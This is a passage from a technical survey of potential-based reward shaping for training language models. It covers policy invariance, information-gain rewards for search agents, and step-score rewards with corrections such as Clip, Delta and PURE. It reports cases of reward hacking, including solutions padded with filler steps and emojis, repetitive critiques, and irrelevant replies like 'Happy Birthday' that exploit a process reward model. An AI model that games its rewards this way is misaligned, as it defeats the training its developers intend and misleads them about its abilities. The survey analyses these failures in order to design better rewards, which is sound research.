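When $\gamma_F$ is larger than γ, the agent gains this extra reward by spending time in states with high potential. In the loop example, plain differences in potential ($\gamma_F = 1$) would make each lap worth 0.14 and circling forever worth 0.52. Finishing would still be better, at 0.95, but if the outcome reward were only 0.3, finishing would be worth 0.38 and the best policy would be to circle. Plain differences are correct when training does not discount, as is usual for language models.

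Without discounting, every episode must eventually end, whichever policy is followed. Otherwise returns can grow without limit, and policies can't be compared by their returns. Capping the length of a solution is enough to guarantee that every episode ends.

The potential must also be zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why with an agent that chooses between two final states. The first has an outcome reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has an outcome reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first state whenever γ exceeds 10/99. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't affect which policy is best because the agent can't change it, but the agent's actions can change the discounted final potential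 $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$.

Setting the final potential to zero makes the last step subtract all the credit the agent has built up. This applies wherever an episode stops, including when a solution hits a length limit. Without discounting, any other constant would also work, since it would add the same amount to every solution. With discounting, other constants would not work because $\gamma^T$ shrinks as the solution gets longer, so a positive constant would favour short solutions.

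In tasks that never end, the final term vanishes if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. That argument does not cover tasks that end. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model's progress scores as a potential and proves invariance for endless tasks, but then tests the result on a three-state problem that ends, with γ = 0.9. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best achievable return reportedly falls from 0.90 to 0.71. With a final potential of zero, it would have fallen by exactly 1, to −0.10. The best policy stayed the same in all four tests, but the problem has only one final state, and a final potential below about −1.7 would have made never finishing the better choice.

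Some designers keep the final potential on purpose. *PhysEDA* (2026), a method for placing components on an electronic circuit, starts every attempt from an empty layout, so the starting potential is constant. The remaining correction depends on the final layout, and the potential is meant to correlate with the score from a circuit simulator. The final potential therefore acts as a second objective, which preserves the best layouts only as far as it agrees with the original one.

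A potential may change during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee survives if each potential is taken at the time the agent visits the state:

$$F(s, t, s', t') = \gamma \Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t).$$

The amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state must be the amount added when it arrived. Suppose state B in the loop example has a potential of 0.5 when the agent arrives, and an update lowers it to 0.2 before the agent leaves. Subtracting 0.2 instead of the recorded 0.5 would leave the agent with 0.27 of added reward that should have cancelled (the difference of 0.3, discounted by one step).

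To test the result, Devlin and Kudenko gave agents in a maze a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time they entered a square. The shaping reward never stabilised, and it was much larger than the penalty of 1 per step. The agents still learned the shortest route, which takes 41 steps, though more slowly than agents without shaping. Until then, some researchers had believed that a potential had to stabilise before the agent's behaviour could.

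*Length Value Model* (2026), a more recent paper on language models, proposes using a model of response length as a potential. It recommends freezing that model because the standard guarantee does not directly apply if the potential changes along with the policy. The original theorem does assume a fixed potential, but Devlin and Kudenko's version covers changing potentials as long as the recorded values cancel. Freezing is therefore not required, though it is a simple way to avoid bookkeeping errors.

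### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora gave a simple interpretation of how shaping affects a learner and proved it for *Q-learning*, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects one entry after each step. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, the algorithm moves $Q(s, a)$ a fraction of the way towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$.

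Consider two learners with the same experiences. The first receives shaping rewards and starts from a table $Q_0(s, a)$. The second receives no shaping rewards and starts from $Q_0(s, a) + \Phi(s)$. At the first step, the correction for the shaped learner is

$$r + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_0(s', a') - Q_0(s, a).$$

The correction for the other learner contains the same terms. Its $\gamma\Phi(s')$ comes from the estimate for the next state, and its $-\Phi(s)$ comes from the entry under correction. Both tables therefore change by the same amount at this step and, by induction, at every later step. The two learners' entries for every action in state $s$ always differ by $\Phi(s)$. Nearly all common ways of choosing actions depend only on the differences between action values, so learners that use them also behave identically.

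Shaping with a fixed potential is the same as giving Q-learning an initial guess about how good each state is. Experience eventually overrides a bad guess, but this can take a long time. Wiewiora points out that if the starting values are too low, the number of steps an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, whereas optimistic starting values lead it to try everything and find the goal sooner. Devlin and Kudenko show that the equivalence fails when the potential changes during learning, because an initial guess can't include later changes.

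### The potential as a baseline

Language models do not keep a table of action values, and most current methods adjust their parameters directly in proportion to the return that follows each step. When the final potential is zero, the shaped return from step $t$ onwards is

$$G'_t = G_t - \Phi(s_t).$$

With an outcome reward $R$ at the end and no discounting, this is $R - \Phi(s_t)$. The potential acts as a baseline because it depends on the text before step $t$ and not on the step the model then chooses, so it leaves the average update (the expected gradient) unchanged. This holds at every stage of training, as long as the algorithm adds up all the later rewards.

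An attempt at the prime problem shows how the step rewards cancel. Let the potential be the chance of success, which starts at 0.60. When the model lists the eight primes, the potential rises to 0.90 and the step earns +0.30. The model then adds the numbers up wrongly and answers 78, so the potential drops to zero and the rest of the solution earns −0.90. The return from the first step is 0.30 − 0.90 = −0.60, so the update makes the correct list less likely. An outcome reward of 0 with a baseline of 0.60 also gives −0.60. The update favours the list only on average over many attempts. Nine in ten attempts that open with the list succeed, so its average weight in the update is 0.9 × 0.40 − 0.1 × 0.60 = +0.30.

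The potential can change the noise in the updates. If the model solves a problem with probability $q$, the average squared weight on an update is $q$ without a baseline and $q - 2q\Phi + \Phi^2$ with the potential $\Phi$ as the baseline. For $q = 0.60$, a potential of 0.60 reduces this average from 0.60 to 0.24. A potential that is too optimistic has the opposite effect, as *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) shows with a one-step example. For a problem that the model solves 10 per cent of the time, a potential of 0.50 raises the average from 0.10 to 0.25. This can easily happen early in training if the potential reflects what a much better policy could achieve.

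### Why a good potential can still speed learning

A potential can help more when the algorithm learns from estimates instead of the whole return. Q-learning, for instance, uses its estimate for the next state. If that estimate starts at zero, information about a distant reward spreads back one step at a time, while a potential supplies an estimate immediately.

The ideal potential is the *optimal value* $V^*(s)$, the highest expected return available from each state. The expected immediate reward for an action, including shaping, is then $Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$. This is zero for the best actions and negative for all others, so even a myopic learner, which considers only the next reward, would choose correctly. If the prime problem has an optimal value of 0.90 at the start, the correct list earns 0 and the sum of 190 immediately earns −0.40. Klassen concludes that a designer should try to approximate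 $V^*$, which is known exactly only once the problem has been solved.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the choice of potential matters. They trained agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient algorithm that also trains a *critic* to estimate future returns. In the lava task, the agent must find a single opening in a line of lava on a 9-by-9 grid. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest safe path. Each row of the table summarises ten runs in which the agent saw a 7-by-7 area.

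| Added reward | Average success during training | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 76% | 1 | 23% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 61% | 3 | 53% |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 93% | 0 | 29% |
| Ordinary progress bonus | 0.00 | 0% | 10 | 8% |

The shortest-path potential sped up learning because it led the agent through the opening, which agents without shaping often failed to find. Its advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant here, but clearer when the agents saw a smaller area. The straight-line potential had no detectable benefit, even though both potentials leave the best policies essentially unchanged.

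The deaths in lava are a side effect of the rule about final potentials. In these experiments the potential was negative until the episode ended, so any step that ended the episode raised it to zero. Halfway to the goal under the straight-line potential, stepping into lava immediately earned about 0.50, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over an episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so the best policy still avoids the lava, but an inexperienced agent responds to the immediate reward first.

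Even an accurate potential can hinder learning. In an easier task with a wall in place of the lava and a 5-by-5 view, all ten agents without shaping learned, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential moved in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small positive rewards for circling that a negative potential produces under discounting. They raised the potential by a constant, which turned those rewards into small penalties, but two of ten agents still failed. They leave the cause open, and suggest that the critic may have been unable to learn from such a limited view, or that the algorithm's rescaling of rewards may have interfered.

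## When paying for better estimates is a form of shaping

Market payments and potential-based shaping rewards both cancel in the middle, and without discounting they can be exactly the same payments. Suppose an estimator reads the text that a model has written so far and assigns a probability to each possible answer. Let $p_t$ be its estimate after step $t$, let $y$ be the true answer, and use the score of the estimate as the potential:

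$$\Phi(s_t) = S(p_t, y).$$

With γ equal to 1, the shaping reward for the next step is

$$\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) = S(p_{t+1}, y) - S(p_t, y).$$

This is what Hanson's market pays someone who moves the estimate from $p_t$ to $p_{t+1}$. Ana, Ben and Chloe's changes could also be three steps of one model's reasoning, worth 1.00, −0.32 and 1.00 bits. The market pays each person separately, but a model trained on the whole return receives the sum of the three rewards, so only that total affects which policy is best.

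The estimator might be the model in training, a frozen copy of it, or a separate model. Below, we treat the estimator as a fixed function of the text.

### A potential that uses the hidden answer

This potential depends on $y$, which the model cannot see, but the training program computes the rewards and already uses $y$ to check the final answer. The true answer stays the same whatever the model writes, so every attempt at a question has the same starting score $S(p_0, y)$. Averaged over many questions, this score is the same constant subtracted from every policy's expected return.

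The argument fails if the estimate is about something the model can influence, such as whether its own answer will be right. Suppose the estimator initially assigns success a probability of 0.60 and is certain of the result by the end. The logarithmic rule then gives a total reward of $\log_2(1/0.60) = 0.74$ bits if the model succeeds and $\log_2(1/0.40) = 1.32$ bits if it fails, because failure was less expected. A model trained on these rewards alone would do best by failing predictably. Setting the final potential to zero would not help, because the starting score now depends on the result. Using the success probability itself as the potential, as in the prime-number example, is safer because it depends only on the text so far.

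### Replacing the outcome reward or adding to it

A developer can pay for improvements instead of an outcome reward or in addition to one.

(a) *The payments replace the outcome reward.* If the goal is a good final estimate, as it is for a forecasting model, the outcome reward is $R = S(p_T, y)$. The payments add up to $R - S(p_0, y)$, so they rank all policies as $R$ does. The shaping theorem gives the same result if the end of the attempt counts as one more step, leading to a state with zero potential. That step's shaping reward of $-S(p_T, y)$ cancels its outcome reward of $+S(p_T, y)$, leaving only the payments for changes to the estimate.

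(b) *The payments are extra.* Here $R$ is a separate reward for a correct answer, and the total is

$$R + S(p_T, y) - S(p_0, y).$$

The starting score still doesn't distort incentives, but the final score is now a second goal. This second goal disappears only if the potential always ends at the same constant, such as zero. We can call this requirement from the previous section the *final-potential condition*.

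The payments telescope, but their sum still contains the final score, so adding them to a correctness reward is not necessarily harmless. A developer who correctly observes that the payments telescope can easily overlook this.

Breaking the final-potential condition is harmless in one case. Suppose the potential is the chance of success, and the checker's verdict sets its last value to 1 or 0, so that the final potential equals $R$. If the step rewards have weight $w$, the total is $(1 + w)R - w\Phi(s_0)$, which ranks policies just as $R$ does. Bahrpeyma makes a similar allowance, stating that the converse of the shaping theorem holds only up to a positive rescaling of the reward and an added constant.

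### A wrong answer that earns more

Consider a model that can search the web before answering a question. The estimator initially gives the true answer a probability of 0.25. In response A, the model finds nothing useful but remembers the right answer. In response B, it finds a page that strongly supports the right answer, but misreads the page and answers wrongly. The estimator ends at 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. The table uses the logarithmic rule in bits, with a weight of 1 on the step rewards.

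| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 1 | 0 |
| Final probability of the true answer | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Payments for changing the estimate | log₂(0.25/0.25) = 0 | log₂(0.75/0.25) = 1.58 |
| Total without an ending payment | 1 | 1.58 |
| Ending payment that brings the potential to zero | 0 − log₂ 0.25 = 2.00 | 0 − log₂ 0.75 = 0.42 |
| Total with the ending payment | 3 | 2 |

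Without the ending payment, B earns $1.58w$ and A earns 1, where $w$ is the weight on the step payments, so the wrong answer B earns more when $w$ exceeds $1/1.58 = 0.63$. The ending payment restores the original gap of 1 at any weight. It is positive because logarithms of probabilities are negative, and it is larger for A because A's step payments total less.

A smaller weight would fix this example, but no positive weight is safe in general under the logarithmic rule. If the right answer had a final probability of 0.01, B would lead by $\log_2 75 = 6.23$ bits in step rewards and would rank first at any weight above about 0.16. The lower the final probability the estimator gives a right answer, the smaller the weight has to be. A bounded score limits this problem. If the potential is the probability itself, two responses can differ by at most 1 in their final potentials, so any weight below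 1 keeps every right answer ahead of every wrong one.

Even then, the best policy may change. Suppose the estimator starts at 0.25. One search strategy always finds the right answer but leaves the estimator at 0.30, while another finds it nine times in ten and leaves the estimator at 0.95. With plain probabilities and a weight of 0.9 on the improvement, the average rewards are 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 1.05 for the first strategy and 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 1.53 for the second. The less accurate strategy gets the higher average reward, even though every right answer still earns more than any wrong one.

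### Why the potential form is not enough for text

In the loop example from the previous section, the potential form made an agent that returned to state A lose all the potential it had gained since leaving. A language model never returns to an earlier state, because its state is the whole text so far. Even writing "let me start again" adds to that text and so puts the model in a new state.

As a result, every possible step reward has the potential form. Let $f_k$ be any reward for step $k$, and define the potential of a text as the reward accumulated so far:

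$$\Phi(s_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{t} f_k, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1}) = f_t.$$

This is a valid potential because the text includes all earlier steps, which determine the rewards the model has collected. The same construction works with discounting if we multiply each past reward by $1/\gamma$ for every step since.

For example, a reward of 0.10 for every correct step is the change in a potential equal to 0.10 times the number of correct steps so far. The harmful bonus of 0.10 for opening the prime problem with the sum of 190 is also the change in a potential, which is 0.10 for every text that opens with that sum and 0 for every other text. This is possible only because the potential is not required to return to zero at the end.

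Every step reward here can be written as a difference of potentials, so showing that a reward has this form proves nothing about a language model's incentives. For the same reason, Ng and colleagues' converse rules out no reward here until the ending is specified. In this construction, the final potential is the total bonus, so the final-potential condition requires every complete solution to collect the same total.

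The construction can also make any step reward harmless by subtracting the total step reward the model has accumulated when it finishes. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) applies this to *intrinsic rewards*, which are bonuses an agent gives itself, such as for reaching unfamiliar situations. It lets the potential depend on any set of variables, including the agent's history, and restores the guarantee by setting the potential to zero at the last step.

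Subtracting everything has a drawback in tasks where only reaching a goal earns a reward, which *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers. With a final potential of zero, all attempts that miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. The paper's method deliberately keeps the final potentials. Developers of language models face the same choice, because one of the main reasons to use step rewards is to distinguish promising failures from hopeless ones.

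### Search agents paid for information

*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces IGPO, a method for training a model that answers questions by searching the web over several turns. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails, so IGPO also rewards each turn that raises the probability the model assigns to the true answer.

Let the true answer $a$ consist of $L$ tokens. After each turn $t$, the training program inserts the true answer and reads off the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens. The original version of the paper combines these into

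$$P_t = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log \pi(a_j \mid \text{question, turns } 1,\dots,t,\ a_{<j})\right),$$

which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The reward for turn $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} P_t - P_{t-1} & \text{for } t < T, \\ \text{F1}(\hat a, a) & \text{for } t = T. \end{cases}$$

The model gives its answer $\hat a$ in the last turn. F1 measures the word overlap between $\hat a$ and the reference answer, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. A badly formatted answer gets a fixed penalty instead.

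Before any normalisation, the rewards for a properly formatted attempt add up to

$$\text{F1}(\hat a, a) + P_{T-1} - P_0.$$

This is case (b) without the final-potential condition. The reward is given for information up to the next-to-last turn, but the last turn's reward does not subtract the accumulated potential. An attempt that finds good evidence and then answers wrongly keeps the credit for its search, so IGPO can rank one failed attempt above another.

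Later accounts differ on whether the reward uses logarithms. *A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) restates it with plain probabilities, as in the original, while others describe changes in log-probability. The difference probably comes from a 2026 revision of the IGPO paper, which compared both versions and found that logarithms worked slightly better when the information rewards and the outcome rewards were normalised separately. The table shows average F1 scores, as percentages, on seven question sets for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

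| Training reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Both, plain probabilities, normalised together | 47.6 | 58.7 |
| Both, plain probabilities, normalised separately | 48.0 | 59.4 |
| Both, log-probabilities, normalised separately | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The main result is that combining the two rewards produces a large gain, especially for the smaller model, which fails more often and so learns less from outcomes alone. This gain does not show that IGPO preserves outcome incentives.

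The extra goal may be fairly harmless in this case. If $P_{T-1}$ were exactly the chance that the model would go on to answer correctly, its average over many attempts would equal the average correctness, and the extra term would reward the search turns for correctness a second time. The original IGPO reward comes close to this, but it uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the chance of producing it is 0.36, but the geometric mean is 0.60. The training program also inserts a standard sentence before the true answer, whereas in a real attempt the model reasons again first. Even so, the similarity would help explain why rewarding information gain alone works about as well as rewarding outcomes alone.

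This single comparison of accuracy could miss many kinds of reward hacking, so Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding from it that their reward is not subject to hacking. They also tested the reasoning more directly. They took questions that models trained by both methods had answered correctly, removed the final answers from the responses, and asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to work out the answers from the remaining text. For the larger models, Gemini succeeded 92.0 per cent of the time with IGPO and 89.0 per cent with GRPO. One would expect this difference if the extra goal led the model to write down more of the evidence for its answers, which correctness alone does not require.

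With logarithms, the information payments match the logarithmic market scoring rule more closely. For a given answer, they equal the market's payments with stakes of $b = 1/L$, so longer answers have smaller stakes. But the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of an average, so the extra term no longer counts correctness twice. The potential is also no longer bounded, so under the unnormalised reward an attempt with the right answer but a very low $P_{T-1}$ can score lower than one with a wrong answer.

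The revised paper describes a failure in which the step reward amplified a fault in the data. A training question asked who wrote *Childhood*, a title that several authors have used. The model found Nathalie Sarraute's book of that name, but the dataset listed a different author, so the turn received a reward of −0.81. An outcome reward would also penalise the answer "Sarraute", but IGPO penalises the search as well, and the final turn's reward does not offset that penalty. IGPO scored below GRPO on about 3.6 per cent of the test questions, and Wang and colleagues say ambiguous training questions like this one were the main cause.

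*CIGPO* (2026) keeps the same structure, rewarding each evidence-reading turn with the change in log-probability and the last turn with an F1 score. It takes the probabilities from a frozen reference model, so the potential stays fixed during training, but the last estimate remains in the sum.

*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a similar method, shows that a developer can meet the final-potential condition and still get good results. It trains search agents on changes in the log-probability of a correct answer, as computed by an earlier copy of the model. The proof sets the potential after the last turn to zero, so the guarantee depends on the last turn's reward subtracting the potential reached just before it. Stopping the shaping rewards one turn early would turn the method into case (b).

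On seven question sets, the 7-billion-parameter model gave an exactly correct answer 41.7 per cent of the time with TIPS, against 37.3 per cent with PPO and outcome rewards alone. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 33.6 per cent with TIPS and 30.2 per cent with PPO. These results are not comparable with IGPO's, because the search tools, training settings and measures of success differ. Since the shaping in TIPS can only act as a baseline, the gain should come from steadier learning and not from a change in what the model is rewarded for. The larger model's training curves fit that explanation, since its accuracy drifted down late in training under PPO but stayed high under TIPS.

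### A bonus for good reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim policy invariance for a reward that clearly lacks it. They trained a reward model to judge whether reasoning is well organised, free of needless repetition and locally valid. The training data consisted of about 103,000 pairs of solutions, all with correct answers, in which another language model had picked the better one. They then used the reward model's score $r_t$ as a bonus:

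$$r = r_v\big(1 - \alpha + \alpha\,\sigma(r_t)\big).$$

Here $r_v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, σ maps the score to between 0 and 1, and α is 0.2. Despite its subscript, $r_t$ is a single score for the whole piece of reasoning. The reward is always 0 for a wrong answer and between 0.8 and 1 for a right one.

Their theorem states that this reward has the same set of optimal policies as $r_v$ alone. This is false when, for example, two right answers have squeezed scores of 0.9 and 0.2. Under $r_v$ both earn 1, so always giving either one is optimal. With the bonus they earn 0.98 and 0.84, so only always giving the first is optimal.

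The proof defines a potential from the bonus and adds up the differences in potential, which leaves the bonus for the complete response. Its error is to set the potential to zero for the bare question, where any constant would work, but not for the finished response, where it must be zero. The rest of the proof follows the standard argument that shaping lowers every action value in a state by that state's potential. No reward remains after the finished response, so the value there must be zero with or without shaping, and this relation holds there only if the potential is also zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one of the papers Zhang and colleagues cite for the invariance result, states this requirement.

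The proposed potential is also flawed because it depends on the model's later choices and so is not a function of the current state. It is zero throughout any attempt that ends in a wrong answer, even at steps where the model could still have succeeded. A potential can safely include the true answer to a question because that answer never changes, but it can't safely include whether the model will reach it.

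In practice the failure is mild. On any single problem the model can solve reliably, the best policy under the new reward always gives a right answer, so the bonus only removes some policies from the original set of best policies. Accuracy can suffer when a model must choose between general habits. A habit that always gives right answers with a squeezed score of 0.1 earns 0.82, which is less than the 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.88 earned by a habit that gives right answers 90 per cent of the time with a score of 0.9.

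The experiments showed no such loss on average. Compared with correctness rewards alone, the bonus raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 27.9 to 31.8 per cent on five sets of mostly scientific questions, and from 20.4 to 24.2 per cent on five sets of mathematics problems. Two other models improved by 2.0 to 3.2 percentage points. The bonus was meant to favour better reasoning among right answers, so it had to reward some right answers more than others.

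### What preservation requires

Step payments for better estimates leave the set of best policies unchanged if all of the following hold.

1. The original outcome reward stays in the total with a positive weight. The payments can replace it only if it is itself the score of the final estimate.
2. Each step reward is the change in a single potential, and the amount subtracted on leaving a state equals the amount added on reaching it. If training discounts later rewards, the shaping term uses the same discount factor.
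3. Apart from the text so far, the potential depends only on things the model cannot influence, such as the true answer.
4. All attempts at a problem start from the same potential, whichever policy produces them.
5. The potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, including at a length limit or after a formatting error. Without discounting, the same constant everywhere also works, as does a positive multiple of the outcome reward plus a constant.
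6. Every attempt ends, or discounting and a bounded potential make the remaining term vanish.
7. The training algorithm credits each step with the sum of all later rewards, and does not clip or rescale some of them differently from others.

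## Adding up step scores: repetition, padding and their remedies

Potential-based shaping rewards each step for the change in a score. The most common departure from it is to reward each step with the score itself. A PRM rates every step, often between 0 and 1, and the training program adds all the ratings to the outcome reward. The ratings don't cancel when added together, so if they are positive, a solution can get a higher total reward just by having more steps.

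### Paying the level instead of the change

Let $v_t$ be the PRM's score after step $t$, and $v_0$ its score for the bare problem. Over a solution of $T$ steps, the two kinds of reward add up to

$$\text{levels: } \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t, \qquad \text{changes: } \sum_{t=1}^{T} (v_t - v_{t-1}) = v_T - v_0.$$

A step that leaves the score at 0.9 earns another 0.9 if the reward is the score itself, but nothing if the reward is the change in score. When the score itself is rewarded, six such steps earn 5.4, which is more than the reward for a right answer if that reward is 5.

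Adding up step scores rewards padding even when the PRM is perfect. If each score is exactly the chance of success and the model only has to write down the answer, 77, then every remark it makes first adds another 1 to the total. Discounting caps the total, but the model can still increase it by delaying the answer. Negative scores encourage the model to write fewer steps, because each step lowers the total.

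Wang and colleagues used a language model to write reward functions for grid worlds, and they note the same danger, that a bonus repeated at every step can favour long episodes. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, but it may still change which behaviour is best.

*TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, tests whether the model could answer correctly before and after using a tool, and rewards the difference. A tool call that leaves a right answer right therefore gets no reward. The paper's proof of policy invariance assumes a final potential of zero. *TACO* offers this proof only as support for the form of the reward, partly because GRPO's normalisation changes the reward that the model finally receives.

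### An experiment with raw scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, showed that using levels as rewards can fail badly. They trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems using PPO. To label a step for the PRM's training data, they had another model finish the solution eight times from that point, and called the step correct if any attempt succeeded. In their main experiments, they gave a correct answer a weight of 5 and the PRM's scores a weight of 1.

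The original model solved 24.90 per cent of the problems in the MATH test set with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. Training with the success reward alone raised accuracy to 30.58 per cent. Adding the raw PRM scores lowered it to 11.16 per cent after a single pass through the training data, less than half the original model's score.

Solutions became longer and contained many more steps. In one example, the task was to find the tenth term of a sequence. The solution opened with headings such as "Understand pattern", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and ended in steps that were just a single word or an emoji. Its return was 146.42, and no step can score more than 1, so it must have had well over a hundred steps. The PRM gave some of the last steps only 0.12 to 0.20, but even these low scores added to the total.

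Later experiments had similar problems. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, rewards from two ordinary step-scoring models rose rapidly while accuracy fell and the text became almost entirely repetitive. The paper's own reward, based on success probabilities, did not have this problem. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learning to write critiques received a process reward for matching points that people had made. When the reward counted only how many human points were covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also penalised irrelevant points worked for longer, but eventually the model began repeating identical critiques and its outcome reward declined.

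Averaging the scores removes the unlimited gain but not the incentive to pad. Three steps that score 1, 1 and 0 average 0.67, and adding seven trivial steps that each score 1 raises the average to 0.90. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward with 40 per cent of its weight on the average step score and 60 per cent on an overall verdict, and the number of steps rose steadily during training. Under a different scheme with no penalty on steps, solutions instead shrank to a single step.

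### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$F_k = \min(v_k - \eta,\, 0).$$

A step that scores above the threshold η adds nothing to the total and a step below it reduces the total, so padding can't raise it. However, a correct but unusual step may score below η, so a right answer that uses it gets a lower total than one that doesn't.

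*Delta* subtracts the next step's score. For a solution of $K$ steps, the rewards are

$$F_k = \begin{cases} v_k - v_{k+1} & \text{for } k < K-1, \\ v_{K-1} & \text{for } k = K-1, \\ 0 & \text{for } k = K. \end{cases}$$

These rewards telescope, but in the opposite direction from shaping:

$$(v_1 - v_2) + (v_2 - v_3) + \dots + v_{K-1} = v_1.$$

Delta's total includes the score of the first step, which the model chooses, whereas shaping leaves only the potential of the prompt, so Delta is bounded but not policy-invariant. Suppose one opening leads to a right answer 90 per cent of the time and scores 0.30, while another does so 80 per cent of the time and scores 0.95. With Gao and colleagues' weights, the first has an expected return of 5 × 0.90 + 0.30 = 4.80 and the second 5 × 0.80 + 0.95 = 4.95, so the opening that leads to fewer right answers earns more reward.

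Delta also affects the later steps, even though their scores cancel in the total. The return from step $k$ onwards is $R + \alpha v_k$, where $R$ is the weighted success reward and $\alpha$ is the weight on the PRM. This return includes the score of the chosen step itself, whereas shaping would leave only a baseline. The matching deduction of $v_k$ falls on step $k-1$, and the algorithm ignores earlier rewards when it updates step $k$. Each step is therefore trained to score well on its own as well as to lead to a right answer. Filler later in the solution adds nothing to a step's return, so Delta can stop padding while the PRM's scores still influence training.

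The table gives Gao and colleagues' results on MATH. For sampling accuracy, the model draws each token at random from its own probabilities.

| Training reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Success reward | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Success + learned outcome score | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Success + raw PRM scores, first epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
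| Success + normalised PRM scores, second epoch | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Success + normalised PRM scores, fifth epoch | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Success + Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Success + Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Success + Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The corrections prevented the collapse, but the best of them improved greedy accuracy by only 0.86 percentage points over the success reward alone, which could be luck. Gao and colleagues got better evidence by repeating the comparison on five other models, with up to 7 billion parameters. Clip and Delta together improved sampling accuracy on MATH for all six models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, and greedy accuracy for five of them. The learned outcome score had no effect, presumably because it only estimates a verdict that the training program already has.

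### Counting only the weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the adding up itself. Developers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often judge each one by its lowest-scoring step. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, trains the model on the same quantity. If step $w$ has the lowest score in the solution, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} v_w & \text{for } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{for } t > w. \end{cases}$$

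The lowest score counts against the worst step and every step before it, and later steps don't count. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is close to 1 for the lowest score and close to 0 for the others, and the training code then adds them up as usual. An extra step cannot raise the minimum, so padding has no benefit.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a wrong solution that has three preliminary thinking steps and six solving steps. Their PRM scored the faulty steps negatively. Summing the scores gave the first thinking step a weight of +2.54 and every solving step a negative weight, so the model would learn to think about the problem without trying to solve it. Taking the minimum lowered the probability of all nine steps, with the largest drop at the first error.

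They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at about step 25, even when true answers supplemented the PRM. By step 80, average accuracy on five sets of competition-style problems had dropped from the original model's 39.5 per cent to around 30 per cent. Taking the minimum score instead kept training stable for more than 200 steps. On one of the test sets, the model reached the same accuracy as with true answers alone in about 30 per cent as many training steps.

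| Reward, with PURE's minimum for PRM scores | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.5% |
| True answers for all problems | 48.3% |
| PRM only | 49.3% |
| PRM, plus true answers for a tenth of problems | 53.3% |

The 53.3 per cent average depends heavily on one small test, AMC23, where the combined reward scored 82.5 per cent and the other two rewards each scored 60.0. On the remaining four tests, all three rewards average between 45 and 46 per cent. Cheng and colleagues also report the best saved version from each run, which favours unstable methods. Still, the combined reward also came first on two other base models, where its advantage over the reward based on true answers did not depend on AMC23.

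With the PRM alone, reward hacking returned at about training step 270. The PRM's reward rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had begun giving irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The PRM scores text from left to right, without access to what comes later, so a harmless opening gets a high score even if nothing follows. A reward based on the weakest step is especially vulnerable to this, because a response with no real steps contains no bad ones. Supplying correct answers for some of the problems prevented the reward hacking.

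Cheng and colleagues describe two other kinds of hacking. In one, summed scores encourage the model to think without solving the problem. The other appeared when they subtracted a baseline for each step instead of each token. This penalized solutions with more steps, so the model learned to put everything into one very long step.

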